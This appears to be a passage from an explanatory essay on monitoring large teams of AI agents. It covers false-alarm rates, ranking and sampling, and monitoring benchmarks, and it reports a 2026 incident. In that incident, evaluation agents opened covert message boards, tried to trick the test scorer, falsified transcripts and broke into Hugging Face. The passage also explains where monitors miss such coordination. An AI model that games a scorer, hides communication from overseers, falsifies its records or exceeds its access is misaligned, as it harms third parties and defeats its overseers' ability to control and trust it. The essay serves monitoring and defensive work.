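With 1,000 agents, the monitor flags 63 per cent of harmless runs, even though it correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless trajectories. If one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, the monitor flags about 6,300 harmless runs and at most ten harmful ones out of 10,000.

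A monitor's false-alarm rate is also hard to confirm when it is as low as 0.001 per cent. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless trajectories to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

Copies of one model often behave alike, so false alarms may not be independent. In the extreme case, a phrase in every agent's brief sets off the monitor in all 1,000 trajectories or in none. The monitor then flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless runs but raises 1,000 alarms in each, so the average is still one false alarm per run, the same as if the alarms were independent.

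The manager could investigate only when the monitor flags at least five agents. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, this reduces the share of harmless runs she investigates from 63 to 0.4 per cent. The rule would still catch a large group of misbehaving agents, but it would miss a single one, however dangerous.

A monitor with a high published score can still raise many false alarms. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful trajectory a higher score than a random harmless one. Suppose a monitor ranks 1 per cent of harmless trajectories above every harmful one and the other 99 per cent below. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it can't catch a single harmful trajectory without also flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones, or about ten in a run of 1,000 agents. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) objects to AUROC because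 it counts performance at false-alarm rates that would overwhelm the more resource-intensive review behind the monitor.

### Ranking, sampling and summaries

A reviewer with little time can rank the trajectories by the monitor's score and read only the top ten. This fixes the amount of reading regardless of the false-alarm rate, but a harmful trajectory ranked eleventh goes unread. F and G would rank near the bottom because each did only what the manager had permitted.

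A ranking also requires some idea of what to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) depends less on this because it compares groups of trajectories and picks out behaviour distinctive of one group. It can therefore reveal problems nobody had thought to define. But if almost all the agents in a run misbehave in the same way, the reviewer needs trajectories from a normal run for comparison.

Reviewers can read a random sample of trajectories without first defining misconduct, and the sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common a behaviour is. If 100 of 1,000 agents misbehave, a sample of 50 trajectories has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. If only one agent misbehaves, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The chance that the sample includes both F and G is about 0.25 per cent.

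Summaries let a monitor cover every agent. If a model condenses each trajectory to 300 tokens, the summaries of 1,000 trajectories total 300,000 tokens, which some models can read at once. The monitor can then find only what the summaries include. A summary of F's work might include the fact that F copied the rota to look for idle buses but leave out the dates, which identify the driver.

These methods work better together. A reviewer could use summaries and rankings to find a suspicious agent, then read the full trajectories of every agent that exchanged material with it. A small random sample would help estimate how much this search misses.

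### Checks on the critical path

A monitor that must clear work before the run can continue also delays the run. If it holds each sub-agent's report in the bus run for a minute, the answer arrives at minute 17 instead of 14, because B, C and D are all on the critical path.

False alarms can cause much longer delays in large teams. Suppose an orchestrator waits for 1,000 sub-agents that all finish at about the same time, and each alarm pauses one of them for 30 minutes while a person investigates. At the 0.1 per cent error rate, 63 per cent of harmless runs finish half an hour late, and the average delay across all harmless runs is 19 minutes.

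A monitor can avoid these delays by reading the log while the agents keep working, but it may not raise an alarm until after the harm is done. One compromise is to delay only actions with effects outside the run and to check everything else in parallel.

### How early a failure shows

A monitor that works in parallel is most useful if it recognises trouble early. StepShield, a test described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, measures when a monitor detects harm as well as whether it does.

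*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what auditors can find before, during and after a run. Before a run, the auditor has only the list of tools and permissions and must pick out those the task doesn't need. Across 1,187 such lists, flagging everything gave an F1 score of 0.60, a set of simple rules 0.65 and a language model about 0.70. In one of the six sources of these lists, the first tool was always the one the task needed. A high score on that source is therefore not evidence of good judgement, because a rule that accepted the first tool and flagged all the others got a perfect score.

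During a run, the auditor has to predict from the first part of the log whether the agent will fail. Zhao and colleagues used 376 runs from SWE-Gym, a set of software repairs, and 660 from tau-bench, which simulates customer service. They set an AUROC of 0.70 as the minimum for a useful warning; random guessing scores 0.5.

On SWE-Gym, there is no clear evidence that the graph of dependencies between steps gives an earlier warning of failure than the size of the run does. Given the first quarter of each run, a model that used the dependencies scored 0.74, and a linear model of size alone scored 0.63. But failed runs tend to be shorter, and a more flexible model of size alone scored 0.79. Adding dependencies to the flexible model changed its score by 0.005, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.020. On tau-bench, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete log.

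The SWE-Gym scores probably also overstate how early a real monitor could act. Zhao and colleagues define a quarter of a run by its final length, so the size of that quarter reveals how long the whole run will be, which is information a live monitor doesn't have.

The SWE-Gym and tau-bench runs each involve a single agent, and failing at a task is different from causing harm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors detect misbehaviour, but not whether they can locate it in a long record. It notes that researchers lack datasets with fully verified labels for misbehaviour. These tests are weak evidence about harm that many agents cause together. The best-documented example of such harm is a real incident.

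### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the intended communication graph had no edges between agents. Some of them still found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the actual communication graph developed. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, though OpenAI did not know this. While looking for other ways to pass, they noticed one another's activity on a shared service for software packages and began using it as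 a message board. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents also formed a chain of command that did not appear in the spawn tree. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, nine agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. None of them was its sub-agent, so a monitor that grouped agents by subtree would have treated them as unrelated.

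OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people and monitoring tools had noticed parts of the problem much earlier.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
| :- | :- |
| Around 26 May | An internal team observes an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the board and the evaluation behind it; on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
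| 5 July | After agents' activity brings down the shared service, an alert leads responders to a serious compromise of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents start new message boards |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the intrusion |

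Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Responders could treat each alert as a fault in one service or evaluation, but together the alerts showed agents repeatedly finding ways to communicate. According to OpenAI, when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the compromise in early July, they did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

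### What investigators could and could not reconstruct

METR worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts selected for signs of intrusion. It later added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the board, and METR then substantially revised its account. Following the communication graph evidently turned up many relevant agents that the search for signs of intrusion had missed.

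To estimate how complete this record was, METR took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, though, so the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A small share of the communication went through other channels and wasn't in the copy of the board. METR couldn't determine why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July.

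Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the surviving transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board itself, but could not rule that out either, because they had gained administrator access to the system before OpenAI made the copy.

Most transcripts were too long for the investigators to read, often running to many millions of tokens. METR delegated much of the reading to agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and these agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one described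 a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR believes careful people with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes but could not have done the work in the six days available.

The investigation did not cover the first message boards in May or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period investigated as 7 to 13 July. METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

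### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already used models to monitor other models' reasoning and actions, mainly when its staff used agents for coding. It has extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also introducing a common baseline of monitoring for accounts, networks and control systems across its research environments, with additional sensors on individual machines.

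OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the evaluation kept running while its behaviour was still poorly understood. OpenAI is also building tools to stop all evaluations of a given type and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page.

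The planned escalation rules will treat unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a possible sign of misalignment. This is probably the most relevant change for monitoring teams of agents, because an unexpected edge in the communication graph becomes a reason to investigate even when no single message looks dangerous.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what to look for, and it does not report a false-alarm rate. In an evaluation with 20,000 harmless agents, a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 20 false alarms. If each took 30 minutes to dismiss, they would take up ten hours of staff time.
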